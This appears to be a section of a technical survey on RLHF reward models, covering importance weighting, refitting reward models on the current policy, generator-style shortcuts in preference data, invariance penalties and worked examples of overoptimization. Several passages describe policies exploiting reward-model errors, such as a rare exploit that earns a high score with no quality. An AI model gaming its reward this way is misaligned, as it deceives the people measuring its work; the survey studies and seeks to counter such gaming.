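Importance weights for long texts vary enormously. A response is a sequence of many tokens, and its probability is a product over all of them, so small changes per token multiply. If the logarithm of the ratio is 50 for some pair, its weight is $e^{50}$, about $5 \times 10^{21}$, and that pair would swamp the rest of the dataset. Ackermann and colleagues therefore flatten the weights by raising them to a small power, which is 0.001 in their main experiments:

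$$\left(e^{50}\right)^{0.001} = e^{0.05} \approx 1.05$$

The pair now counts 5% more than a pair that both policies are equally likely to generate. Even two pairs whose log-ratios differ by 100 have weights only about 10% apart.

The main experiments flatten the weights in a further way. They replace $w$ with

$$\frac{w}{0.9 + 0.1\,w}$$

before taking the power. This can't exceed 10, so the final weight can't exceed $10^{0.001}$, or 1.002. A log-ratio of −50 still gives 0.95. The refitted reward model therefore minimizes almost the same loss as the first one, on the same pairs. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that the small exponent roughly amounts to averaging the ratio over the tokens, but for their 106-token chat responses that would take an exponent of about 0.009.

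Their ablation, from single runs with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, points to another source of the improvement:

| Summarization method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, resetting the value network and optimizer | 60.0% |
| PPO, with the new KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

Three rounds of the full method gained 12.1 points, of which 7.9 came from moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model. The full method's lead after two rounds is 1.1 points, less than the variation between runs in the main experiment, but it grows to a more substantial 4.2 points after three rounds. Weakening the KL penalty in ordinary PPO did not match the full method.

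Something other than weighting could also explain the remaining lead. A reward model retrained on the same pairs makes somewhat different mistakes, so a policy that has learned to exploit the first model's errors may lose part of its advantage. Retraining without weights (an exponent of zero) would test this, but the smallest exponent in the experiments is 0.001. In a two-round comparison, larger exponents didn't improve the win rate, which was 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2% for exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03. At 0.03, a log-ratio of 50 gives a weight of 4.5, so these weights change the loss considerably. If weighting caused the gain, stronger weighting should probably have made more difference.

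The idea works in a toy problem where a two-dimensional action replaces the text and the reward model has only four hidden units. The researchers used the raw weights in this problem. Refitting made the reward model more accurate around the current policy, and the policy came close to the optimum in three rounds, while ordinary PPO stagnated. This supports the theory of covariate shift under misspecification. In the language model experiments, the whole procedure improves on PPO, but there is little evidence that the correction for the policy's distribution is the reason.

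### Adapting to the policy without new labels

The current policy's responses are plentiful, and several methods use them without asking anyone to judge them. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, Lang, Huang and Li (2024) train a policy in the ordinary way, retrain the reward model using that policy's responses, and then train the policy again, starting from the fine-tuned model.

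One variant creates new preference pairs by consensus. The policy writes ten responses to a prompt, and another model groups those that mean the same thing. If at least half fall into one group, a response from that group becomes the winner and a response from outside it becomes the loser. These labels agreed with the experiment's simulated annotator 59% of the time, compared with 52% when the policy judged its own responses and 56% when the old reward model judged them.

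With a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, human judges preferred the method's answers to a reference model's 57.4% of the time, compared with 55.1% for PPO. The improvement did not hold consistently when Ackermann and colleagues reimplemented the method. On summaries with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, it scored 57.1%, below PPO's 62.9%, and its results varied widely between runs. On short chat, it did slightly better than PPO with Pythia and worse with Qwen.

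Consensus may also be unreliable after overoptimization has begun. If most of the policy's responses share an exploit, the largest group will contain it, and the method will label that group the winner. The synthetic winners already averaged 510 characters, compared with 449 for the losers. The method also skips many open-ended prompts, such as a request to describe one's day in five words, because the responses seldom agree.

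The other variant uses a penalty that resembles invariance. It treats two responses by the current policy to the same prompt as two views of the same content, and encourages their features to share information and have similar distributions. This may remove superficial differences, but a strong enough penalty would also remove the differences that make one response better than the other. The variant still improved the simulated win rate from PPO's 46.8% to 49.1%, while consensus labels reached 50.2%.

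*MetaRM* reports that, as the policy trained, the reward model's scores for two responses to the same prompt moved closer together, and interprets this as the reward model becoming less able to tell responses apart. The paper describes the policy's output distribution as the environment, but it adapts the reward model to the newest environment instead of requiring invariance.

Each training step first moves the reward model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction that spreads out its scores on the current policy's responses. With $J$ for the spread and $\eta$ for the step size, the temporary parameters are

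$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\, \nabla_\theta J(\theta)$$

The method then computes the gradient of the ordinary pairwise loss at $\theta'$ on the old labelled pairs and applies that gradient to the original $\theta$. To a first approximation, this favours parameters where improving the fit to the labels also separates the policy's responses.

However, wider score gaps aren't necessarily correct. The method has no labels showing which of the new responses should score higher. The responses may also have become more alike in quality as the policy settled into one way of answering, in which case the smaller gaps were right.

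The results improved for several rounds and then declined. On requests for help, GPT-4 chose the policy's responses over the initial model's in 39% of comparisons after one round, 62% after two, 73% after three and 67% after four. Performance also peaked in the third round on harmful requests, and it peaked in the fourth on summaries. On the dialogue data, the reward kept rising in the fourth round while quality fell, which is overoptimization again. The developers relied on GPT-4 or human judges to recognize when to stop, so the method delays the need for fresh judgements but still requires them.

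A newer method, from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), updates the reward model at every step of reinforcement learning. The reward model also reads the policy's hidden states, the internal activations that the policy computes for each response. Each update treats the response that the reward model scores highest for a prompt as the winner and the one it scores lowest as the loser. A further loss term sharpens the differences among the scores. To save time and memory, the method updates only the final scoring layer and the module that reads the hidden states.

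The researchers also tried a simpler version that updates only the scoring layer, without hidden states. The results with RLOO, another algorithm that compares responses to the same prompt, were mixed:

| Reward model | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Chat, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 75.3% | 28.4% |
| Scoring layer updated on its own labels | 66.9% | 31.0% |
| Full method, with hidden states | 81.6% | 34.5% |

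The figures are win rates, and those in the chat column are corrected for length. On summaries, updating the scoring layer on the reward model's own labels was considerably worse than leaving the model unchanged. One reason is that the pairwise loss always falls as the winner's lead grows, so each update widens the existing gap between the scores. If the top-scoring response is an exploit, the model becomes more confident in it.

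The hidden states carry information that changed the outcome. When the researchers replaced them with random noise, the chat win rate fell to 25.4%, below the frozen model's. In the Llama experiment, the full method also raised the reward model's accuracy on UltraFeedback's test pairs from 72.3% to 78.6% without new labels.

This success raises doubts about the premise, shared by refitting and invariance, that a response's score should depend on its quality and not on the policy. The hidden states depend on the policy's current parameters, so the same text can receive different scores at different points in training even though its quality hasn't changed. That may be harmless while the reward model only ranks the current policy's responses, but it would make the scores unsuitable for comparing checkpoints.

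### Collecting new labels on the current policy

The direct way to refit a reward model is to collect human judgments of the current policy's responses. The early experiments in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* did this, and Anthropic did it roughly weekly in its 2022 project. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) attributes Anthropic's choice to a shortage of data on high-scoring responses, where the reward model was poorly calibrated. Meta followed a similar procedure for Llama 2 in 2023, and *MetaRM* cites it as the expensive alternative to its own method.

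Repeated labelling takes more than annotators' time. Lang and colleagues object that it turns one training run into a cycle of data collection, reward modelling and reinforcement learning, and that developers must keep the quality of the labels high throughout.

Wolf and colleagues measured the effect of this cycle over four rounds, using a 410-million-parameter policy, small reward models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model as the annotator. In each round, the latest policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled them, and the researchers trained a new reward model and then a new policy. They ran nearly every variant of the experiment with eight random seeds.

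Fresh labels reduced overoptimization. With the first reward model, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved a KL distance of about 200 from its starting point. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at large distances. This was true even when the reward model was trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons, so the benefit didn't come just from having more data. But most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

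Training the reward model on comparisons from all rounds gave higher gold scores than training it on only the newest, which fitted it most closely to the current policy. Part of this advantage came from the larger dataset, but a mixture of old and new comparisons totaling 1,000 also did slightly better than 1,000 new ones. One likely reason is that these experiments restarted the policy from the fine-tuned model in every round, so it passed through its earlier ways of writing again and the reward model had to score those accurately too.

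That finding weakens the claim that only the current policy matters. The best variant was pooled training on responses from several policies, with no invariance penalty. Each round supplies a new policy, so the rounds would make natural environments. Adding a penalty across them would test invariance directly on data developers already collect.

Refitting the reward model also doesn't repair a policy that has already overoptimized. When Wolf and colleagues continued training the previous round's policy instead of restarting, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. They attribute this to falling entropy, meaning that the policy's responses had become too uniform for further training to change them much. Restarting avoids the problem but discards any useful behaviour the policy had learned.

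In mathematics, a program can check a final answer, so labelling the current policy's responses takes almost no effort. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses these labels to update the reward model at every step. In a preliminary test, 96% of the answers the program accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of all correct answers, often because it failed to parse the format of the rest. *Cooper* therefore uses the program only to choose the winner in each training pair. For each problem, an accepted response from the current policy becomes the winner, and an assistant language model rewrites it into a wrong solution that becomes the loser.

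Unlike consensus labels or the reward model's own rankings, these labels add outside information about correctness. The researchers report less exploitation of the reward model and a 0.54% gain in average accuracy for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which is small given the added complexity.

How the pairs are built may be part of the problem. The policy writes every winner and the assistant rewrites every loser, so a reward model could predict all the labels by detecting the assistant's style. The reward model also receives a reference answer, which is a better basis for scoring, but the loss doesn't force it to use the reference. Ahuja and colleagues analyse this kind of confounding, and it recurs each time new labels are collected this way. Developers could counter it by having the assistant also rewrite some wrong solutions into correct ones, so that its style appears among both winners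 and losers.

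## Whether generator style can be told from quality

Advocates and critics of invariance disagree about what it means when knowing which policy wrote a response helps predict its label. If policy A's responses usually beat policy B's, A's may be better, or people and the reward models trained on their choices may favor features of A's responses that don't improve them.

When style and quality always occur together, no penalty can separate them. Suppose that A's responses are always correct and use bullet points, while B's are always wrong and use none. A reward model that gives $a$ points for correctness and $b$ points for bullets then has the same margin in every A–B pair:

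$$m = a + b$$

Giving two points for correctness, two points for bullets, or one point for each produces the same scores on these responses, and therefore the same loss and the same value of any penalty computed from the scores. Requiring features that don't reveal which policy wrote a response would mean removing both correctness and bullets, since either one identifies the policy. Within-policy pairs don't help, because their two responses match in both correctness and use of bullets. The network will probably rely on bullets, because they are easier to detect than a wrong date.

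Real data are rarely this extreme. How well a reward model can learn to tell style from quality depends on how often style fails to predict quality in its training data, and developers influence that when they choose which responses to compare.

### How easily a response reveals its author

Language models are easy to recognize from their writing. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected 11,000 responses from each of five chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and trained a classifier to name the model behind each response. On new responses it was right 97.1% of the time, where guessing gives 20%. The researchers then altered the responses and trained a new classifier on each altered version:

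| Version of the responses | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% |
| Words in random order, no punctuation or formatting | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with the text masked | 73.1% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Summarized in one paragraph | 58.1% |

Word choice reveals a lot about which model wrote a response, but the classifier can still identify the model after paraphrasing or translation changes the words. The models' responses must therefore also differ in content. According to the descriptions that Sun and colleagues collected, ChatGPT tends to explain in depth, while Claude keeps to the main points. Some readers will value the depth, so this difference may count as one of quality.

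The finding complicates the requirement that a change of style not change the score, because A's response rewritten in B's words still has the content A chose. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of individual users' preferences, paraphrases every response and finds that reward models' preferences persist, which it takes as evidence that they don't rely on stylistic shortcuts. The test is good evidence that the models don't rely on particular phrases, but because paraphrasing keeps the content, they could still respond to an author's habits in choosing it.

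Models from the same family are harder to tell apart. With four sizes of Qwen 2.5, a classifier's accuracy fell to 59.8%, where chance is 25%. When one Llama model wrote all the responses and only the sampling method changed, a classifier distinguished two methods with 50% to 60% accuracy, hardly better than chance. Pairs of responses from one model therefore reveal little about the policy behind each response, even when the sampling settings differ.

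Style also passes between models through training. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a Qwen model on Llama's responses and another on Gemma's, and a classifier could tell the two copies apart with 98.9% accuracy. A model that developers hold out to test a reward model may therefore write much like one in the reward model's training pool.

A reward model can pick up a generator's style without using it to predict labels. *One Bias After Another* notes that reward models seem to favour the phrasing of the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, which also supply many of the responses in public preference data. This is consistent with reward models having learned to prefer familiar styles, but the responses from these families could also be better written.

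### One fixed pair of generators

Delta learning, which always labels the larger model's response the winner, ties authorship to the label completely. Curci and colleagues worked out how much any single style feature then predicts. Let $p_c$ be the share of the larger model's responses that have the feature, and $p_r$ the share of the smaller model's. The rule used earlier for bullets, which picks the response with the feature and otherwise guesses, has an accuracy of

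$$\text{Acc} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

To prove this, let $P_{10}$ be the probability that only the winner has the feature, and $P_{01}$ the probability that only the loser has it. The rule is right in the first case, wrong in the second, and right half the time otherwise:

$$\text{Acc} = P_{10} + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - P_{10} - P_{01}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(P_{10} - P_{01})$$

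Pairs in which both responses have the feature add equally to $p_c$ and $p_r$, so $P_{10} - P_{01} = p_c - p_r$. If this difference is negative, reversing the rule makes it positive, which gives the absolute value. Curci and colleagues assume that the two models' responses are independent, but the result holds without that assumption.

With the earlier rates of bullet use, 90% and 10%, bullets alone predict 90% of the labels. Collecting more pairs doesn't change this, because the difference in bullet use is a property of the two models. More data only makes the estimate of that difference more precise and the shortcut easier to learn.

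A reward model can use a style feature to predict labels even when the average gap between the generators is zero. Suppose half the prompts are about mathematics and half are about programming. The larger model uses a certain heading in 80% of its mathematical answers and 20% of its programming answers, and the smaller model does the reverse. The heading predicts nothing overall, but a reward model that can tell mathematics from programming can use it to predict 80% of the labels in each subject.

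If the larger model's response is always labeled as better, the best possible predictor recognizes which response the larger model wrote. Quality helps only as a clue to authorship, so a reward model that judged quality perfectly would do worse on the training data than one that ignored quality and recognized every author.

To test the consequences, Curci and colleagues took the preference dataset for OLMo2-1B-SFT, a small open model. Many models wrote the dataset's responses, and a language model judged which response in each pair was better. They kept the prompts and replaced the responses with those of one larger and one smaller model from the same family. They did this for five pairs of models from the Qwen 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families, then trained with DPO.

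OLMo2-1B-SFT gained an average of 4.80 points over four benchmarks when trained on the original data. When trained on the single-pair data, it lost an average of 0.14 points across the five pairs, and gained only 0.67 with the best pair. Six other models, of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, were also trained on one of the Qwen pairs, and each had a better average with the original data.

The training curves fit the explanation. During training on single pairs, the models learned to rank winners above losers about 27% more accurately than on the original data, but they scored worse on benchmarks. They had learned something that predicted the labels but was of little use elsewhere.

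Length was an obvious possible explanation for three of the five pairs, where the larger model's response was longer 81% to 87% of the time, compared with 55% for winners in the original data. But the two OLMo pairs had no such pattern and still lowered OLMo2-1B-SFT's average, so the researchers looked at formatting in answers to school mathematics problems. They gave a simple classifier eleven features other than length, such as bold text, numbered lists and the symbols that mark a final answer. The classifier rated a random winner above a random loser 83% of the time for one OLMo pair and 100% of the time for another pair, which they chose as an extreme case.

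Some of these features may reflect quality as well as style, because a stronger model may follow a required format more reliably. Curci and colleagues argue that if a task required a certain answer marker, both models would use it and it would predict nothing, but this assumes that both models follow the format equally well. The researchers also didn't retrain without the style features, so their evidence that these features caused the poor results is indirect. Delta learning's earlier success with a Qwen 2.5 pair doesn't necessarily contradict their findings, because their formula implies that the shortcut is weak when two models write alike.

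### Pools of generators

A pool weakens a style feature when the model that uses it sometimes wins and sometimes loses. Curci and colleagues show that accuracy then depends on the gap averaged over all pairs:

$$\overline{\text{Acc}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\,p_c - p_r\,]\,\big|$$

This holds if the judge ignores the style feature itself. Two generators can be enough to show the effect. Suppose a judge prefers the bullet-loving model's response in 60% of pairs and the other model's in 40%. The gap in bullet use between winning and losing responses is 0.8 when the bullet-loving model wins and −0.8 when it loses, so it averages 0.16. Bullets then predict 58% of the labels, instead of the 90% they would predict if that model always won. Such reversals are more common with a larger pool of generators.

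The exception is a style that stronger models share. If better models also write longer answers, length will still predict the label no matter how many models are added to the pool. Curci and colleagues leave this case to future work, although the disagreement about invariance depends on it. Including large and small models from the same series, as Cui and colleagues did for UltraFeedback, helps to the extent that models in the series share a style.

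The result also covers only one feature at a time. A reward model that recognizes each author can learn each author's win rate, even if no single feature predicts the label across the pool. Recognizing authors stops helping the model predict labels only if every author wins about as often as it loses.

The original dataset differs from the single pairs in having both more generators and a judge. To separate the two, Curci and colleagues built a pool of nine models without a judge. They sorted the models into three tiers by benchmark results, drew two models from different tiers for each prompt, and always labelled the higher tier's response the winner. The figures are average gains over seven benchmarks:

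| Trained model | Single pairs | Nine models, no judge | Original data, with judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.55 | 1.45 | 3.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.82 | 2.00 | 3.83 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 0.15 | 0.54 | 2.64 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.52 |

More variety helped three of the four models, mostly on a test of following instructions, but it closed at most about two-fifths of the gap with the original data. One reason may be that authorship still determined every label, since responses from the three top models always beat responses from the three bottom ones. The pool only made each style feature a weaker clue to the winner. A judge, by contrast, can choose a weaker model's response when it is the better one.

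For safety training, even a pool of judged responses from several models may be worse than pairs from one model. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used DPO to train six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same 10,000 prompts, with responses from different sources. The source made little difference on general benchmarks. On harmful requests designed to get around safeguards, models were safest when trained on their own responses, with a reward model choosing the best and the worst. Responses pooled from 6 or 11 models gave worse results, and the worst results came from pairing a stronger model's response as the winner with the model's own as the loser.

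When GPT-4o wrote the preferred responses, the training loss dropped almost to zero within the first few steps. A linear classifier could also easily separate these responses from the rejected ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models had learned surface differences instead of what makes a response safe. However, a model's own responses are closer to what it would write after training, which could explain part of their advantage.

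### When authorship predicts human labels

People's preferences can track which generator made a response even when no rule tells them to consider it. The names-only predictor in *IsoVRBench* picks whichever of two generators won more of their comparisons in the rest of the data, and it matches 74.1% to 78.2% of human labels. The study also found signs that VideoReward, a reward model trained on human preferences, had learned a ranking of generators. On a benchmark with four generators, VideoReward favoured the two in its training data more than people did and the other two less than people did. Sora, one of the two not in the training data, won 61.9% of its comparisons when people judged them and 47.9% when VideoReward did. With only four generators, a pattern this consistent would arise by chance one time in eight.

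*Style over Substance* (Yang, Ma et al., 2026) reports a similar result for text. In its dataset, people watch a short video and choose the better of two written descriptions of the emotions in it. Seven models wrote the descriptions, and each pair comes from two different models. A simple classifier based on word frequencies identified which model wrote a description 99.5% of the time.

A predictor given only each description's author scored 65.5 on a measure close to accuracy. A 7-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on the descriptions scored 66.5, and the best version that also received the video and sound scored 67.2. Adding the video and sound barely improved predictions of which description fits the video better.

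Yang and colleagues looked at the 552 pairs, about a third of the total, in which the person preferred the author that usually loses. The fine-tuned judges sided with the usual winner on most of these pairs, and on 63% to 80% of them when they answered directly. The researchers think the judges were relying on the authors' styles.

That reading is plausible, but a perfect judge of quality could behave the same way. Suppose the usual winner really has written the better description in 90% of pairs, and people make the wrong choice 30% of the time. The label then contradicts the usual ranking in

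$$0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.7 = 34\%$$

of pairs. In 27 of those 34 percentage points, the person was wrong and the usual winner was better, so a perfect judge would side with the usual winner 79% of the time. An error rate of 30% is high but possible, since each label came from one person and the question is subjective. Several people's opinions on each pair would reduce the errors and make the test more informative, and Yang and colleagues recommend collecting them.

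Yang and colleagues tried to remove the influence of authorship by training a reward model with a penalty that kept its main score from correlating with length or with the author's win rate. The model scored 50.5, about chance, compared with 61.3 without the penalty. This result is ambiguous in the same way. Without the penalty, the reward model may have learned almost nothing except style. It is also possible that better authors wrote better descriptions and the penalty removed that difference in quality along with the style, as the researchers acknowledge it might.

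### Learning from features that rise together

In most real datasets, features tend to occur together but don't always coincide. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, describes what a reward model needs in terms of causal inference: every combination of relevant features must have some chance of appearing in the data.

To measure what happens as combinations become rare, the researchers used UltraFeedback's ratings of truthfulness and of how well a response follows instructions. They defined the true reward as a quarter of the first rating plus three-quarters of the second, and labelled pairs accordingly. The reward model saw only the texts and the labels. Each training set had 15,000 pairs, but the sets differed in how closely an advantage in truthfulness went with an advantage in following instructions. One test used new pairs with the same correlation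 as the training set. The other used only pairs in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better:

| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, qualities in conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

A developer who looked only at the first test would hardly notice the problem. Conflicting pairs are somewhat harder even for a reward model trained on uncorrelated data, but the further fall from 64.5% to 57.8% comes from the training data. These two ratings have a correlation of 0.63 in UltraFeedback as a whole, close to the value in the third row.

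The reason is that only conflicting pairs show which quality matters more. When one response is better on both counts, it wins whatever the weights. If the differences follow a normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, the share of conflicting pairs is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} - \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

The share of pairs in which the two features conflict is 50% with no correlation, 28% at a correlation of 0.63, 14% at 0.9 and zero at 1. The same calculation applies if one feature is style and the other is quality. More data helps as long as the correlation is below 1 and the labels depend on quality, because the number of conflicting pairs grows. Delta learning's labels don't depend on quality.

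Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also tested adversarial training, on Anthropic's preference data. One group of labellers judges helpfulness and another judges harmlessness, and each group mostly sees prompts of its own kind. The reward model can then confuse the kind of prompt with the labeller's objective. The researchers gave it a separate scoring head for each objective and trained its features so that an adversary couldn't guess the objective from them. The test pairs combined one group's objective with the other group's prompts:

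| Share of training prompts that match the objective | Two heads | Two heads and adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

The adversary helped while some labellers still judged the other kind of prompt, but it didn't help at all once prompt and objective always coincided. Even the successful results apply only partly to policies. The features could safely lose information about the kind of prompt, because it doesn't indicate which of two responses is better. Knowing which policy wrote a response, however, may help a good deal in judging its quality.

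The researchers conclude that changes to the model can't replace better data, and they call for experiments in which developers vary one feature of a response at a time.

### Changing one thing at a time

*IsoVRBench* tests video reward models by pairing a generated clip with a worse version of it, made, for example, by cutting the clip into six segments and shuffling them. The shuffled clip keeps every frame, so the two differ only in the order of events. Human raters picked the original clip 100% of the time. The best of nine reward models picked it 60.8% of the time, and six of the nine did no better than guessing.

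Ordinary benchmarks did not reveal this weakness. One popular benchmark ranks the nine reward models in exactly the order of their ability to tell a particular strong generator from a weaker one, but its ranking is not significantly related to their ability to detect shuffled segments.

The researchers then trained reward models on 160,000 controlled pairs, which need no human labels because the original clip is always the better one. One model learned from these pairs alone. Another started from VideoReward, which is the same size and had already learned from a larger set of human preferences. The figures are accuracies on human judgements:

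| Reward model | VBench-2.0 | VideoGen-RewardBench | GenAI-Bench | MJ-Bench-Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoReward, human labels | 56.3% | 73.2% | 69.9% | 66.4% |
| Controlled pairs | 60.1% | 71.5% | 67.9% | 61.2% |
| Human labels, then controlled pairs | 63.5% | 73.3% | 68.2% | 69.0% |

The controlled pairs helped most on VBench-2.0, the benchmark that includes the two generators absent from VideoReward's training data. Most of the improvement came from the five of the eight kinds of controlled pair that use the same generator for both clips. Leaving out the remaining kinds, which replace the original generator with a weaker one, lowered accuracy by only 0.5 to 1.9 points on the other three benchmarks. On new prompts, the trained models also recognized shuffled clips 84.9% and 89.5% of the time, although shuffling was part of their training.

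The benefit extended to reinforcement learning. The researchers trained a video generator against each of the three reward models and asked people to compare the results. The generator won 55.4% of its comparisons when trained with the controlled-pair model, 51.2% with the combined model, and 43.3% with VideoReward.

Rewriting a response to add bullets may change other things too, and it leaves traces of the model that did the rewriting. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by having a language model rewrite a response to strengthen one feature, such as jargon, and then rewrite the result to remove that feature. Comparing the two rewrites cancels much of the rewriter's own style.

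For each of five features, three people judged 100 such pairs, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with those of four reward models. For vague language and for jargon, the reward models disagreed with people on more than half the pairs. For list formatting, they disagreed on only about 15%, because both the reward models and the people strongly preferred lists. A developer who treated list formatting as irrelevant and penalized it would have made the reward model less accurate on these prompts.

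An edit can show that a reward model responds to a feature, but human judgements of the same edit are needed to tell whether the feature is a shortcut or a quality. Bharadwaj and colleagues added edited pairs to the training data, with the version that had more of the unwanted feature labelled the rejected response. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while performance on RewardBench stayed about the same. The remaining disagreement shows that training against these features is only a partial remedy.

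### Choosing pairs that separate style from quality

Yang and colleagues suggest another remedy, which needs no edits. Developers would keep cross-policy pairs but balance them so that each policy wins half. In the earlier example, policy A's response wins 85.7% of the pairs with exactly one correct response. Keeping all of policy B's wins and an equal number of A's leaves 28.6% of these pairs. In the remaining pairs, bullets predict the label half the time, and correctness still predicts it every time. Unlike a penalty that matches the two policies' features, balancing allows A to have a higher average score.

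With imperfect labels, however, balancing overcorrects. Suppose annotators mislabel one pair in ten. Many of B's wins are then labeling errors, and balancing keeps all of B's wins while discarding most of A's. In the balanced data, A's correct responses beat B's wrong ones only 71% of the time, while B's correct responses beat A's wrong ones 97% of the time. A reward model can predict these labels better by penalizing A's style, even though balancing was meant only to remove an undeserved bonus for it. Strict balancing is therefore risky when one policy is much better and the labels are noisy.

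In within-policy pairs, which POLAR's fine-tuning is designed to use, authorship can't predict the winner because the same policy wrote both responses. These pairs show which differences matter among one policy's responses. They can still contain shortcuts, for instance if a policy's longer answers also happen to be its better ones. They also can't show the value of a habit that a policy always has or never has. If policy A always checks its arithmetic and policy B never does, only a cross-policy pair or an edited response can show how much checking improves responses.

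Developers could combine the three kinds of comparison. Suppose within-policy pairs show that a correct answer beats a wrong one 90% of the time, and that people otherwise choose at random. A alone is correct in 48% of all A–B pairs, B alone in 8%, and the remaining 44% are ties. If only correctness mattered, A should win

$$0.48 \times 0.9 + 0.08 \times 0.1 + 0.44 \times 0.5 = 66\%$$

of them. If A actually wins 74%, something else about its responses accounts for the other 8 percentage points. This calculation relies on the assumption that the same pair of texts gets the same judgement whoever wrote it.

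To find out what the difference is, the developers could have a third model rewrite A's responses twice, once in A's style and once in B's, and ask people to compare the two versions. If people prefer A's style when the content is the same, style explains at least part of A's extra wins, and the developers have to decide whether to reward it. If people have no preference, the reward model is probably missing something about the content, and an invariance penalty would only make that harder to learn.

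Existing datasets don't quite allow this. UltraFeedback, for example, has no pairs in which both responses come from the same policy. Sampling a second response from each of the open models in its pool would supply such pairs, but they would need new labels.

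## Whether invariance holds for the policy that reinforcement learning produces

Even if developers separate style from quality, so that their reward model treats every policy in its training data alike, reinforcement learning will apply the reward model to a policy that isn't in those data. Developers can't collect this policy's responses in advance, because the policy forms as it learns from the reward model's scores, including the mistaken ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a "reward-model generalization gap" as the mismatch between how well a reward model predicts preferences on its training distribution and on the optimized policy's distribution.

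Before the proposal for reward models, Arjovsky (2019) suggested a similar use of past policies in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, for agents that estimate their future returns. Such an agent has data from its earlier policies and needs estimates for its next one, so the earlier policies could serve as training environments. Arjovsky left the idea for future work and warned that a new policy may reach situations that the old ones never visited.

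### Selection on the reward model's error

Suppose every training policy writes responses whose true quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model's score is this quality plus an error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The error is independent of quality, style and the policy that wrote the response.

No invariance penalty can detect this error, because the scores have the same distribution for every policy, the loss and the best scale are the same in every environment, and changing a response's style does not change its score.

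A developer now samples 100 responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. The scores have a variance of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, so their standard deviation is 1.118. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies 2.508 standard deviations above the mean on average, which gives an expected score of 2.80. With $q$ for quality, $e$ for the error and $s$ for the score, Gao and colleagues show how such a score divides:

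$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathrm{Var}(e)} = 0.8\, s$$

Of the 2.80 points, 2.24 are quality and 0.56 are error.

Selection favours responses that the reward model overrates, so its errors on them don't average zero. If another model simply wrote better responses, with an average quality of 2.24, the reward model's errors on those responses would still average zero. Selection also makes ranking harder, because among selected responses, the reward model tends to overrate the worse ones more. It correctly orders about 85% of pairs of ordinary responses, but only about 72% of pairs in which each response was selected as the best of 100.

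Responses selected by a reward model would therefore make a good environment for revealing its errors, but developers can produce them only once they have a reward model. Anthropic's second batch of comparisons was close to such an environment, because an earlier reward model had helped to choose the responses. But such a batch mainly reveals the earlier model's errors, and the next model may make different ones.

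In this example, quality keeps rising as the developer samples more responses, although more slowly than the score. Gao and colleagues point out that noise of this kind can never make quality fall, so the decline in their experiments must have another cause. Rare, large errors are one possibility. Suppose one response in 10,000 contains an exploit that earns a score of 10 although its quality is 0:

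| Responses sampled | Expected quality, no exploit | Expected quality, with exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.24 | 2.22 |
| 1,000 | 2.90 | 2.62 |
| 10,000 | 3.44 | 1.27 |

With the exploit, quality rises and then falls, as in the overoptimization curves. Treating pairs of policies as environments would hardly help to find the exploit, because a set of 2,800 response pairs, about the average for one combination of models in UltraFeedback, would usually contain no examples of it.

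### How many policies invariance needs

Invariance penalties target errors that vary from policy to policy, such as an undeserved bonus for bullet points. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, calculated how many environments are needed to remove all such errors. In their model, some features have the same relationship to the label in every environment, while others, the unstable features, have a relationship that changes with the environment. They assume that all features are normally distributed around a mean that depends on the label, and that the developer has unlimited data.

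In the linear setting, invariant risk minimization succeeds when there are more environments than unstable features, apart from degenerate cases. If the environments do not outnumber the unstable features, and none of the environments is redundant, the method's best solution relies on unstable features. This solution still has a single head that is optimal in every environment, and it predicts the training labels better than the stable features alone.

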